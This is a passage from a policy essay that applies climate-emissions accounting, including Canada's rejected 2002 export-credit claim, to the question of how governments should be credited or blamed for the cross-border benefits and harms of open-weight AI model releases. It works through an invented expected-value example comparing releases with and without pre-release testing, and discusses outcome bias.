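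Canada asked for this kind of credit in *Proposal on cleaner or less greenhouse gas-emitting energy* (2002), a document of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). Canada argued that its exports of natural gas and hydroelectricity kept the United States from burning more coal. It estimated the emissions that would occur without those exports, subtracted the emissions from producing and transporting them, and put the benefit at 82 million tonnes for 2010. It asked for credits of up to 70 million tonnes a year.

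An article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options objected that Canada wanted a reward for unintended benefits of business it was already doing. It also argued that Canada should have considered only the exports it would lose without the credits, rather than comparing its exports with none at all. The article estimated that Kyoto would make Canadian gas 3.4% more expensive. Even a smaller claim of 30 million tonnes would be justified only if that increase cut gas exports by 20%, and no study had found buyers anywhere near that sensitive to price.

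The European Union opposed the request. Canada ratified the protocol in December 2002 without the credits. Negotiators had still not finished discussing the issue the following June, according to the UNFCCC's *Issues relating to cleaner or less greenhouse gas-emitting energy* (2003).

Business guidance also rejects set-off. Global ELR's *WBSCD publishes new guidance on avoided emissions* (2023) explains that companies should separately report the emissions their products avoid, and should not present them as offsets to their own. The guidance takes this position even though set-off is easier to defend for carbon than for almost anything else. A tonne avoided in Pakistan makes up for a tonne emitted in China, since both affect the same atmosphere and the same people. With open-weight models, a gain for a clinic in Nairobi does nothing for a bank customer harmed in Seoul.

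### The same rules for models

Suppose a clinic in Nairobi and a gang in São Paulo both download a Chinese model, and the gang uses it to rob customers of a Korean bank. If the model is compared to a fossil fuel, training it is like extracting the fuel, and running it is like burning the fuel.

| Rule | Who gets the effects | China's account |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The country where someone runs the model | Nothing: Kenya gets the clinic and Brazil the robbery |
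| Consumption | The country whose people enjoy the results | Nothing, unless the results come back to China |
| Extraction | The country that made the weights | The clinic and the robbery, both in full |
| World-average comparison | The country that made the weights, compared with an average open model | Only what this model did better or worse |

Every rule in the table treats the clinic and the robbery the same way. A government that cites foreign clinics as proof of its generosity but calls the robbery a Brazilian matter is using extraction accounting for benefits and production accounting for harms.

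The world-average comparison comes closest to measuring marginal contribution, and it would reward a country for publishing models that are safer than its competitors'. But it works badly for a dominant supplier. Most new derivatives are based on Chinese models, so comparing China with an average weighted by derivatives would mostly mean comparing it with itself.

The US government could easily repeat Canada's mistake by taking credit for everything people abroad do with American open models. That would compare its policy with a world in which those models did not exist. Its 2025 action plan deserves credit or blame only for releases that would not have happened without it.

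None of these rules settles who is at fault. Düvel and García-Portela argue that fair accounts should follow moral responsibility, which requires that a party could have known about the harm and avoided it. They moderately defend consumption accounting on this basis, because richer consumers usually know more about climate change and can cut back more easily. The same two conditions are among the grounds for blaming a state over a release.

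### An invented release

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a release would bring people abroad benefits of 100 and ordinary harm, such as fraud, of 40. It also carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 5,000, which is an expected loss of 50. Other models would have produced three quarters of each of these anyway, so the release adds a quarter:

25 − 10 − 12.5 = 2.5

Now suppose the government requires tests before release. The tests and the delay use up a tenth of the benefit but halve the chance of disaster:

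22.5 − 10 − 6.25 = 6.25

If the chance of disaster is 2% instead of 1%, both results are worse. Withholding the model scores zero.

| Policy | 1% chance of disaster | 2% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Release without tests | 2.5 | −10 |
| Release after tests | 6.25 | 0 |

Whether the result is positive depends largely on the chance of disaster. An untested release is worthwhile only if that chance is below 1.2%, and a tested one only if it is below 2%. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, since telling a 1% chance from a 2% chance by counting disasters would take many hundreds of similar releases. Testing is a much safer decision, because it improves the result whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.4%.

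Replaceability, by contrast, changes the size of the result but not its sign if it is the same for benefits and harms. But it may differ between them. If the model is the first that could help someone cause the disaster, perhaps only half of that risk would exist without it. The untested release then scores 25 − 10 − 25 = −10, even at a 1% chance of disaster.

The result also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Someone who gave harms 12% more weight than benefits would reject the untested release at a 1% chance. The tested release would remain worthwhile until harms counted for about 38% more than benefits.

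At a 1% chance, a government that allows the untested release does better than one that bans the model, so it deserves some credit for allowing it. But it also deserves blame for not having the model tested, because skipping the tests gained only 2.5 of benefit and added 6.25 of expected loss. The other 22.5 of benefit was available with the tests, so it doesn't justify skipping them.

### What officials knew and what happened

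If the chance of disaster is 1%, the untested release ends with a gain of 15 in 99 cases out of 100, compared with 12.5 for a tested release without a disaster. Someone who looks only at results will therefore nearly always conclude that the government that skipped the tests did better. Even at a 2% chance, when the untested release is a bad bet, it looks like a success 98 times in 100.

People are prone to the mistake of judging a choice by how it turned out. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated a doctor's decision as worse when the patient died than when the patient lived, even though the doctor had known the same things in both cases. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called a related problem moral luck. If two drivers are equally careless about their brakes, most people blame the one who hits a child far more than the one who gets home safely.

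A government's decision should be judged by what its officials knew or could have found out. Düvel and García-Portela discuss the common argument that most emitters could plead ignorance until 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report. They add that this excuse doesn't cover companies such as ExxonMobil, which had good information in the 1970s and 1980s. The same standard applies to benefits. If a chemist in Ghana unexpectedly discovers a drug with Qwen's help, the drug counts as a benefit, but it doesn't show that Beijing decided wisely.

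Results still matter to the people affected. They are also evidence about the odds, though a release that goes well is very weak evidence. If officials think the chance of disaster per release is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, one release without a disaster should lower their probability that it is 2% from 50% to 49.7%. Fifty such releases in a row would lower it only to 38%, while a disaster on the first release would raise it to 67%.
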